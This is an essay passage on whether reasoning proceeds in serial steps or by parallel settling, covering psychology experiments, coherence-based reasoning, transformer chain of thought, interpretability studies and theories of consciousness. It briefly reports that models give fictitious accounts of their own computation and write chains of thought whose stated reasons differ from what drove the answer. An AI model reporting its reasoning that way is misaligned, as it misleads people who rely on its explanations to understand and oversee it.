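Peirce's cable has a similar weakness. Suppose three arguments each have a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and any one of them would establish the conclusion. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 97 per cent, but if all three rely on the same doubtful document, the chance is much closer to 70 per cent.

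Settling between steps kept Mathis and Mozer's addition module on track, but it could not correct a wrong answer that was clear and well-formed. To catch such an error, a person has to compare the answer with something outside the step that produced it.

### Two tasks in a queue

Much of the evidence that people take mental steps one at a time comes from experiments in which they do two tasks at once. If the signal for the second task arrives while a person is still working on the first, the person responds to it late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

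In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) gave 26 people two fairly hard tasks. In one, they heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching place on a screen. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching key. When the second signal came 1.5 seconds after the first, people took 1.07 seconds to respond to it, about as long as when they did that task alone. When it came after 0.3 seconds, they took 1.61 seconds, while their responses on the first task slowed by 0.03 seconds.

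The researchers scanned the participants' brains about five times a second and trained a program to recognise which sound or colour a person was responding to. In the auditory cortex, information about the sound appeared on time even when the other task was already under way. In a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active during many demanding tasks, information about the second task peaked about 0.7 seconds later than usual. This activity tended to start later in people whose responses were delayed longer, but the time of its peak was not related to the length of the delay.

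Scalp recordings of electrical activity show the same division. The early response to a tone arrives on time while a person is still judging a number, but the P300 wave comes late. This delay may also be closely connected to conscious access. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene suggest that the delay and the attentional blink arise from similar cortical stages, and that the same stimuli can produce either effect, depending on fluctuations from trial to trial.

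A simple queue does not explain everything, however. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* used magnetic recordings to follow both tasks and found that the two sequences of brain activity can run in parallel for several hundred milliseconds. After about 500 milliseconds they "repel each other": processing of the first task becomes shorter, and processing of the second becomes longer or starts later. In a pure queue, the second task would not affect the first. Two groups of cells that inhibit each other could produce both changes, so this kind of bottleneck could itself result from competition in a parallel network.

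The tasks in these experiments are also independent, so the delays do not show one step using another's result.

### One result feeding the next

Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared independent pairs of tasks with pairs in which the tasks formed a chain. Chaining made responses slower and more variable, even after accounting for the usual effects of doing two tasks in a row. Passing a result from one operation to another therefore seems to require extra processing. *The Brain's Router*, which presents a network model of the bottleneck, puts each step in a chain at 100 to 500 milliseconds. At that rate, 100 steps would take 10 to 50 seconds, without any pauses or checks.

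Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, examined how well people keep the two steps of a calculation apart. Participants added 2 to a digit, or subtracted 2 from it, and then compared the result with 5. For example, if the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add, the sum is 6, so the correct answer is "larger", although 4 itself is smaller than 5.

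In a strict program, the comparison would start only after the addition had produced the 6. Sackur and Dehaene found that in people it starts early and initially uses the 4 on the screen instead of the sum. People still reach the right answer because the sum then replaces the 4 as the input to the comparison. The brain thus keeps the steps in order with effort, and only approximately. People use two steps, but the task does not strictly require them. A number plus 2 is larger than 5 exactly when the number is larger than 3, so a person could learn to make a single comparison with 3.

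Even a single sum may have stages. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) tracked adults' fingers as they pointed to the answers to single-digit sums on a number line. For 6 + 2, the finger first headed for 6 and then veered slowly towards 8. This correction grew in proportion to the smaller number. The researchers conclude that people process the two numbers one after the other. That fits poorly with the ACT-R account, in which an adult retrieves the whole fact from memory at once. But a network that begins near the larger number and settles gradually on the sum could also produce this smooth change of course, so the finger's path is better evidence of gradual processing than of separate steps.

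### Arithmetic without awareness

Sackur and Dehaene also ran the masked-digit test, in which people could do each operation alone but not one after the other. Dehaene's (2009) lecture on the results, *L'inconscient cognitif et la profondeur des opérations subliminales*, focuses on cases such as 4 + 2, in which the digit and the sum fall on opposite sides of 5. These cases matter most because a person who skipped the addition would still get the others right.

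In the same lecture, Dehaene reports that psychologists no longer regard experiments like Merikle's, on predicting a colour from a word, as conclusive. The argument that unfamiliar sequences of operations need consciousness therefore depends more on the chaining result.

In the masked-digit experiment, the digit appears only briefly and the activity it causes fades fast. The second operation may therefore fail because too little of the first result remains after a few hundred milliseconds, not because the person was unaware of the digit. A fair test would show the stimulus for longer without the person consciously seeing it.

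In continuous flash suppression, one eye sees a stream of bright, changing patterns, which can hide a still image from the other eye for a second or more. Sklar and colleagues (2012) used the method to hide equations such as 9 − 3 − 4, then showed people a visible number to name. They reported that people named the number faster if it was the answer to a hidden subtraction, and concluded that people can do effortful arithmetic with several steps unconsciously.

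*Regressive research* argues that this result could come from the way the researchers selected their participants. Only three of the study's nine experiments included an objective test of awareness. In one of these, an arithmetic experiment, the researchers used the test to decide afterwards whose data to keep. Such tests are noisy. Suppose a person detects enough of the hidden equation to answer correctly 60 per cent of the time in the long run. On a test with 20 two-choice questions, this person has about a 24 per cent chance of getting 10 or fewer right and being classed as unaware. A group selected for low scores will therefore include people who saw more than their scores suggest, and a few of them could produce the whole effect.

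Other work leaves the matter unsettled. *Definitely maybe* questions whether flash suppression can establish unconscious reading and arithmetic. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, describe the method's findings as "strikingly heterogeneous". They tested the suggestion that people process the meaning of hidden numbers when their attention is elsewhere, and found no effect of attention. But *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* cites several studies in which people seemed to combine two unseen numbers.

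Numbers can be combined without chaining operations, though. A network could work out 9 − 3 − 4 in a single step by giving the first number a positive weight and the other two negative weights, without representing the intermediate result of 6. So even if Sklar and colleagues' finding were reliable, it would not show that people chain operations unconsciously. An experiment to show that would need a task in which the second operation can't begin without the result of the first, and some evidence that the person's brain had produced that result.

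### Arguments that move with the verdict

Much deliberate reasoning consists of weighing many considerations rather than following a single chain. Dehaene describes an experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people chose between four cars. When each car had 12 features, people who solved anagrams for four minutes before choosing did better than people who thought about the cars. Critics found that people who deliberated chose worse than people who chose immediately, so the anagrams may not have helped at all. But Dehaene thinks quick judgement may suit decisions that require weighing many features in parallel.

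In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) looked for mutual constraint in slower, more explicit reasoning. They asked students to judge a fictional lawsuit in which a software company called Quest sued an investor, Jack Smith, for libel. Smith had posted a gloomy message about Quest on an electronic bulletin board. Afterwards, Quest's share price collapsed and the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether Smith's message was true, what his motive was and whether it had caused the collapse. Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which has to obey libel law, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which does not.

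Before they heard about the case, the students had rated the same claims in unrelated scenarios, on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated them again after giving a verdict. The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. At first the two groups had similar views. Average support for Quest's side was 0.37 among students who later decided for Quest and −0.20 among those who later decided for Smith. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence in the verdict 4 or 5 out of 5.

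The students' judgements of the separate points also became more consistent with one another. Of the 21 possible pairs among the six points and the verdict, only two had a clear positive correlation at first, but 20 did afterwards. Students who favoured the newspaper comparison were initially slightly more favourable to the telephone comparison as well (a correlation of 0.28). By the end, students who favoured one comparison tended to reject the other (−0.65), although they had learned nothing new about newspapers or telephones.

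Only one of the initial questions predicted the verdict. Students who later sided with Quest were more inclined to think that the law should regulate communication on the internet. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this opinion may have set off the other changes, much as a small difference in input can determine which state a network settles into.

To find out whether the changes came before the decision, the researchers told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before reaching a verdict, and asked for their ratings in the meantime. The ratings had already shifted by then and hardly moved afterwards. But these students had just said which side they were leaning towards, and 24 of the 30 kept to it, so some may have effectively decided before they gave their ratings.

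The shift also seems to affect memory. In a second experiment, 19 students were asked to recall their original ratings two weeks later. Smith's supporters had originally averaged −0.30 but remembered an average of −1.32, as if they had agreed with Smith all along. Quest's supporters remembered their ratings accurately. The sample was small, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

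*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found that people who changed their minds about a case changed their view of the evidence to match. According to Simon and colleagues (2008), similar shifts occur when people apply ambiguous rules, judge one another or draw conclusions about facts.

These results are strong evidence that conclusions influence premises as well as the reverse, but weaker evidence of parallel settling. A student could produce the same ratings by going back over the arguments one at a time and revising each to fit a favoured verdict. Since the process took minutes, it must have involved many conscious contents. Holyoak and Simon's students seem to have adjusted earlier judgements to fit later ones, so constraint can work across a whole train of thought as well as within each content, where the hybrid view places it.

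### ECHO and the broken window

Holyoak and Simon used an extended version of ECHO, a network that Paul Thagard introduced in 1989 to model how people choose between explanations. Thagard had scientific disputes in mind, such as Lavoisier's case for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory.

In ECHO, a hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains, and coherence works in both directions. Hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other, but more weakly when the explanation needs more of them. Similar explanations of similar facts support each other. Claims that contradict each other, or that offer rival explanations of the same fact, exclude each other. Observations have some credibility of their own but can still be rejected. Whether to accept a claim depends on how well it coheres with all the others.

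Suppose a window is broken, a football is on the carpet, a muddy mark is on the wall, and a neighbour reports seeing a stranger in the garden. A stray football would explain the window, the ball and the mark. A burglar would explain the window and the neighbour's report. In a simplified version of ECHO, each hypothesis and each piece of evidence is a unit whose activity runs from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted). Each explanatory link has a weight of 1, the link between the rival hypotheses has a weight of −3, and each piece of evidence receives an outside input of 1. A unit with a net input of n settles at n / (1 + |n|), so a piece of evidence with no other input settles at 0.5.

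| Unit | Evidence on its own | Network starts neutral | Network starts convinced of a burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football broke the window | | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Burglar broke the window | | −0.60 | 0.73 |
| Broken window | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ball on the carpet | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mark on the wall | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Neighbour's report | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

From a neutral start, the network settles on the football explanation because it accounts for more of the evidence. The ball and the mark then become more credible than they were alone, and the neighbour's report becomes less so, as in the students' ratings. But if the burglar unit is fully active at the start, the network stays on the burglar explanation, and the ball and the mark become less credible instead. This state is just as stable, even though it leaves two of the four pieces of evidence unexplained.

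### Coherence as bias

A critic can call these shifts simply bias. The students all had the same information, yet the two groups became confident of opposite verdicts. If the case had a correct answer, at most 26 of the 48 could have found it. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that the process inflates support for whichever verdict a person favours, and that courts make systematic errors because legal doctrine does not account for it. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, use coherence-based reasoning to explain biased thinking in general.

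The shifts are especially damaging to Peirce's cable. Suppose each of six arguments is twice as likely to seem convincing if Quest is right as if Quest is wrong. If a juror judges each argument independently and finds all six convincing, they favour Quest by 2^6, or 64 to 1. If the juror finds the first convincing and accepts the other five only because of it, the six favour Quest by just 2 to 1, though the juror will still feel that six separate arguments agree.

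Still, reassessing evidence in light of a conclusion can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds to blame the football should put less trust in a report that points to a burglar. But they would be wrong to count their distrust of the report as further support for the football theory, since that theory was their reason for distrusting it. The links in ECHO run both ways, so they allow this double counting.

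The change in memory is harder to defend. A student who remembers having always found Smith's arguments convincing can no longer tell that the verdict changed how convincing they seemed. Going through the case again, as Descartes advised, would then only confirm the verdict, because the student would be checking it against judgements it had already changed.

### Checks that do not bend

A useful check compares a result with something the reasoner has not adjusted to fit it. One example is casting out nines, an old method for checking arithmetic. To check that 17 × 24 = 408, a person replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left. 17 becomes 8, and 24 becomes 6. Their product, 48, becomes 12 and then 3, and 408 also becomes 12 and then 3. If the person had misremembered 17 × 20 as 350 instead of 340 and arrived at 418, that answer would have reduced to 4,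 and the check would have failed. A wrong answer picked at random passes only one time in nine. The method misses some common slips, such as writing 480 for 408, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum.

Checks like this can also replace the original steps. The last digit of 17 × 24 must be 8, because 7 × 4 is 28. Casting out nines shows that the product must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 9. The only numbers between 300 and 500 that meet both conditions are 318, 408 and 498, and a rough estimate of 20 × 20 = 400 rules out all but 408. This method never uses the partial products 340 and 68. It finds the one candidate that fits every constraint, as a crossword solver does, although each constraint takes a short calculation.

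Longer reasoning usually has to be done in order. In a 100-step proof, line 60 may concern a quantity that line 59 defines, so mutual adjustment between the lines cannot replace working through them in sequence. But if each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 37 per cent chance. The mathematician therefore also has to check the proof against the original premises, a simple case whose answer is already known, or a second proof by another route. A judge has no simple case to test a verdict on, but could write down a view of each argument before hearing the next and consult the notes at the end.

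## How language models carry out long chains of reasoning

Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT can work through proofs and programming tasks that would take a person many hours. Whether or not they are conscious, they show which kinds of computation are enough to produce coherent reasoning. They also allow experiments that nobody can do on a person. Researchers can read every number inside a model, replace an intermediate result partway through a calculation, and rerun the calculation without the change. The brain may use a different method, but if a model reasons coherently without some ingredient, such as feedback, then coherent reasoning does not require it.

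### One pass and many passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and pass it through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. A layer can process every token of a question at once, but the layers have to run in order. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it contains no loops.

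A language model writes text by picking a token, adding it to the text and making another pass through its layers. In a chain of thought, it writes out intermediate reasoning this way before giving its answer. Each written token enters at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took every layer to compute. A model with 80 layers that answers immediately can carry out at most 80 layer updates in sequence, each depending on the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the longest such sequence can have about 80,000 updates.

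Picking a token also turns a set of probabilities into one definite symbol, much as cleanup did between the steps of Mathis and Mozer's addition module.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose five cups each hide a different object, and a model has to read a list of swaps between pairs of cups and say where each object ends up. If a standard conjecture in the theory of computation is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. A transformer can do it if it writes down the new arrangement after each swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved more generally that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of steps it writes down grows with the length of the question.

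| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Also any problem that only requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, like the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

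The proofs show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The chain of thought serves the same purpose as the notes of Turing's forgetful calculator. The proofs assume a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

Tracking the cups is less serial than it looks. Any two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reduce 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds. A transformer could do this without writing anything if its number of layers grew slowly with the length of the list. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls a problem inherently serial only if the number of rounds has to grow much faster than that. One example is predicting the states of a row of cells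 that are each on or off, where eight simple rules determine a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. For the set of rules called Rule 110, there is no known way to compute the thousandth row in a handful of rounds.

According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, networks can also get past the limit and solve inherently serial problems without producing words, by looping back on themselves or repeating their layers. But the paper proves that diffusion models, which turn noise into a finished image or text over many rounds, stay within the fixed-depth limit however many rounds they run, if each round uses a network of fixed depth. Counting rounds can therefore overstate how much dependent computation a process carries out.

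*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks. In that analysis, writing out a chain of thought helped models mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and very little with common-sense questions. Writing out steps also made models less accurate on some tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate.

Some models do better if they write a row of meaningless dots before answering. The dots give the model more room for parallel work, but they don't lengthen its chain of reasoning. They are the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so they cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Pan and colleagues interpret the improvement differently, and take it to mean that the extra passes supply computational depth.

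### A calculation within one pass

Models can also take several steps without writing anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Claude models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand varied texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Comparing the activity at any layer with these patterns can give a ranked list of words that the model is ready to produce, including some that never appear in its answer.

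Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. The lens found none of the intermediate results in roughly the first third of the layers. Then 21, 42 and 49 rose together in the lens's ranking until they separated about 71 per cent of the way through the stack. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8 per cent of the stack later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. When the researchers altered the model's activity, they found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

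A single pass can therefore run a short serial program. The steps overlap at first, as they did for the people in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment.

An intermediate result might appear in the lens without contributing to the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried swapping results. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although the question never mentions it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They tried this on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen alternatives. The answer changed to match the new intermediate result 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the stack than swapping the answer, so the pattern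 for "spider" did not simply encode the answer 8.

The failed swaps are harder to interpret because the model may have reached those answers by another route, or the lens may not have matched how the model represents the concept. In a related test, swaps worked well for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the models handle small numbers somewhere else or the lens represents them badly, so the arithmetic example warrants some caution.

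A further experiment shows that models sometimes choose a later word before the words that lead up to it. The lens showed that, after a line of verse ending in "night", the model had already planned to end the next line with "fight", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned last word had influenced the word before it.

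To find out which abilities depend on these patterns, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each point in the text across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. But when they removed the patterns from the widest band, it failed almost all two-step questions, and its summaries and translations were worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep track of internally.

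Gurnee and colleagues argue that these patterns act as a global workspace because many different operations use them. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Yet far more of the network's components connect to them than to ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some places, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

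### From a mixture to a single reading

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", moving in small steps from entirely one country to entirely the other. In the early layers, the model's activity changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the activity stayed close to that for one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a certain blend. Even the most ambiguous blends usually produced activity close to that for one country in some sentences and the other country in others.

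This looks like a network settling into one of two stable states, but each layer acted only once. A stack of layers can imitate a fixed number of rounds of a recurrent network if each layer computes one round. Two readings can therefore compete without a loop, as long as the network has enough layers. For the same reason, an all-or-none response in the brain is weak evidence of feedback unless recordings also show later areas changing the activity of earlier ones.

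In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a version of workspace theory that researchers can test in detail. In their first draft, they objected that the study had not demonstrated ignition. They suggested showing images of increasing contrast to a model to see whether the workspace patterns switch on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. The experiment with blended countries partly addresses this.

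But ignition also implies that content entering the workspace keeps other content out. When a model had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell only moderately, and Dehaene and Naccache do not yet consider ignition fully demonstrated. The size of the workspace is also uncertain. About 25 patterns can be active at once, but many are aspects of the same idea. When a model read a list of unrelated words, the lens found only about six of them at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

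Dehaene and Naccache regard language models' lack of self-sustaining recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. During a pass, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the models have no equivalent of the signals that return to the brain's visual cortex. Dehaene and Naccache think two features of the models may reduce this difference. Successive layers can stand in for successive moments, and each token a model writes feeds into its next pass. This feedback carries little information, however, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 17 bits, while the list of numbers that produced it has thousands of entries.

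The lack of a loop from later layers back to earlier ones causes measurable errors. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models often failed two-step questions because they worked out the first answer only after the layers that could have used it. The researchers corrected some of these failures by copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the calculation.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) compares brains and models by measuring how well a system's present state predicts its next state, beyond what outside input already predicts. By this measure, cortical activity in rats and monkeys making decisions was driven mostly by internal dynamics, while five language models working on multi-step answers were driven mostly by their input. Whether the models count as input-driven depends on how many dimensions the analysis uses to describe the input, but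 the difference between animals and models persisted for the two models that the study rechecked with matched settings. The animals and models also did different tasks. In a more controlled comparison of artificial networks that did the same task equally accurately, internal dynamics still distinguished recurrent networks from feedforward ones.

### Several routes to one answer

A language model can use parallel routes even for a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route estimated that the total was near 92. Another worked out that the total must end in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Neither route depended on the other's result. The model combined the two constraints to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

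When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the fictitious accounts people sometimes give of their own thinking. The model had probably learned the explanation from texts about arithmetic, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies seem to have relied on general theories.

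Written chains of thought can be misleading in the same way. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the order of multiple-choice options changed a model's answer, but the model wrote down other reasons for its choice. In other cases, a model made a mistake in a written step, corrected it internally and reached the right answer, but left the mistake in the text. One study found that a model followed its written steps while also trying to guess the answer directly from the question, and that the two routes converged in later layers. Pan and colleagues conclude that a single sequence of text can capture only part of a computation that runs along several routes.

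The more a model needs its written chain of reasoning, the more the chain should reveal about how the model reached its answer. A model can often answer a two-step question in one pass, so the steps it writes may play no part in producing the answer. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than the model has layers, the text has to contain real intermediate results, unless the model has found a shortcut. Shortcuts are common. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, performance on multi-step questions fell to almost a third when the researchers excluded direct associations between the question and the answer.

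### Revising a whole answer

A language model generates a chain of thought one token at a time. Another family of models starts with a guess at the whole answer and repeatedly revises all of it, which is closer to settling. Researchers test these models mainly on very hard Sudokus, large mazes and ARC, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a model with two recurrent modules and only 27 million adjustable weights. The fast module updates until it approaches a stable state. The slow module then uses that state to update itself, which sends the fast module towards a different stable state. This is almost exactly the hybrid that Rumelhart and colleagues proposed. After training on about 1,000 examples, the model scored 40.3 per cent on the first version of ARC, compared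 with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which uses a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought models that Wang and colleagues tested solved none of the Sudokus.

Later work supported the method but not the original explanation of it. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces the two modules with a single small network. The table shows how many of about 423,000 extreme Sudokus each version solved after training on 1,000.

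| Version | Weights | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 87.4% |
| The same, with two separate networks | 10 million | 82.4% |
| The same, with fewer repetitions | 5 million | 73.7% |
| The same, learning only from the last update in each series | 5 million | 56.5% |

The last row shows the change that accounts for most of the Tiny Recursive Model's advantage. Wang and colleagues trained their model only on its last updates, a shortcut whose mathematical justification assumes that the modules have reached a stable state. The Tiny Recursive Model learns from a whole series of updates and does not need that assumption. Repeated revision helped, but the model did not have to settle fully at each stage.

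The model described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) keeps the question, its current answer and a set of working numbers. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working numbers several times, then uses them to improve the answer. Each round can change any part of the grid, so the model can correct earlier mistakes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that recurrent models got steadily closer to the correct grid over 16 steps, while an ordinary transformer still had more than 30 cells wrong.

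Some of the success comes from the training rather than the revision. In August 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found that replacing the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size worked nearly as well. Repeated refinement, especially during training, mattered much more than the two-module design. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that later analyses also attributed much of the success to correcting the model after every round and training it on many altered copies of each puzzle.

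The comparison with chain-of-thought models also went out of date quickly. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC and 8 per cent on the harder second version. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports scores of 28.6 and 0.7 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chain-of-thought model from early 2025. But an early form of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 75.7 per cent on the first version in December 2024, using far more computing power, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved more than half of the second version a year later. The small models' results show that revising a whole answer can solve hard puzzles with little computing power, but they don't show that reasoning in written steps is unable to solve them.

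According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), a model that revises its answer may have trouble forming a single stable one when a maze has several equally short routes. Researchers studying how these models converge therefore use mazes with only one route. Settling networks share this weakness, but a solver that writes its route one move at a time can avoid it by choosing a branch at the first junction.

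### Whether errors have to compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time cannot stay reliable over long answers. If each token has an independent probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct, the probability that an answer of n tokens avoids such errors is (1 − e)^n. The same formula applies to any chain of steps without checks. If e is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens avoids these errors about once in 22,000 attempts.

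By early 2025, models could already complete tasks far too long for such an error rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that, on mostly software tasks, this length was about an hour for the best model then available and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a model writes 20,000 tokens during a one-hour task, then on LeCun's assumptions it can succeed half the time only if no more than about one token in 29,000 is fatal.

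These results refute the assumption that a model's rate of errors it never repairs must stay high enough to make long work impossible. The formula still holds if e counts only those errors. At a constant rate, a model that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete 84 per cent of 15-minute tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The weakest part of LeCun's argument is the assumption that every wrong token is final. Pan and colleagues describe models that tracked a changing situation correctly even when some of the written steps were wrong or missing. A model can also reread its own text and write a correction. When it writes software, it can check its work better by running the program. If a test fails late in a long task, the model can rewrite code from early in the task, so it can revise the whole answer even though it writes one token at a time.

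## Whether a conscious state can be produced one step at a time

Even if the brain forms every conscious content by settling, a computer with one processor could go through the same rounds of updates, one unit at a time, and finish with the same values. If it were fast enough and controlled a body, it could also give the same reports. People disagree about whether it would have the same experience.

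### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists hold that a system's experience depends on how its states affect one another, whatever the system is made of. The best-known argument for this view is in David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by its number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the input and the earlier states of all the components. He argues that any system that shares a conscious system's organisation at a fine enough level has the same kind of experience.

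The level must be fine enough to determine everything the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks that a neuron-by-neuron match is probably enough for a brain, and that a coarser one might do. Copying a person's behaviour is therefore not enough, but the copy doesn't need to reproduce the chemistry inside each neuron.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing the neurons of a person watching a basketball game, one at a time, until only silicon chips remain. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the neuron did. If the resulting robot has no experience, the person's experience either vanished when one particular neuron was replaced or faded along the way. Chalmers thinks a sudden disappearance would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know. If the experience faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink while sincerely describing bright red uniforms. This person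 would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the robot is conscious, though he does not regard the argument as a proof.

The robot's chips all work at once and signal one another directly, so it is not a serial machine. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers extended the series by replacing the neurons with tiny demons that do the same work. Neighbouring demons then combine their jobs until a single demon rushes around the skull, updating a slip of paper for each neuron. The same dilemma arises at each merger. If experience neither fades nor suddenly disappears, the single demon's system is conscious too, because the states on the slips still depend on one another in the same pattern.

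*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) offers a way out of the dilemma. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and "brain" has no sharp boundary. Halfway through the replacement, the pattern is unchanged, but it is unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. There may then be no fact about whether the person has the original experience. The experience would neither fade into a paler one nor switch off at a definite step. An opponent of serial machines could say something similar about the demons. This requires accepting that some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, which many people find hard to make sense of.

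### Wiring and integrated information

Integrated information theory, one of the two theories that the Cogitate collaboration tested, leads to a different answer. It uses a quantity called Φ to measure how far a system's parts influence one another as a whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch explain that a purely feedforward network has a Φ of zero because its input comes from outside and its output never returns to affect any of its own elements. Tononi and Koch call such a network a "perfect" zombie because it could in principle reproduce all of a person's behaviour over a limited time without experiencing anything.

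An ordinary computer is not feedforward, since its processor keeps reading from and writing to the same memory, but the theory still implies that it lacks human-like experience. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to a basic computer that simulated small networks of on/off units. The computer did everything the networks did, but according to the theory it did not have the same experience as any of them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, under the theory, experience depends on physical connections, regardless of what program runs on them. In a simulation of the four-unit network for the ambiguous drawing, for example, the processor reads one number and changes another, so a1 does not physically inhibit b1.

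According to the theory, chips wired together like neurons could therefore be conscious, but the single demon's system could not have the same experience as the brain it replaced. Somewhere in the series of mergers, the experience must change while the reports stay the same. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), by Larissa Albantakis, accepts this kind of result. On this view, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, not on what the system does.

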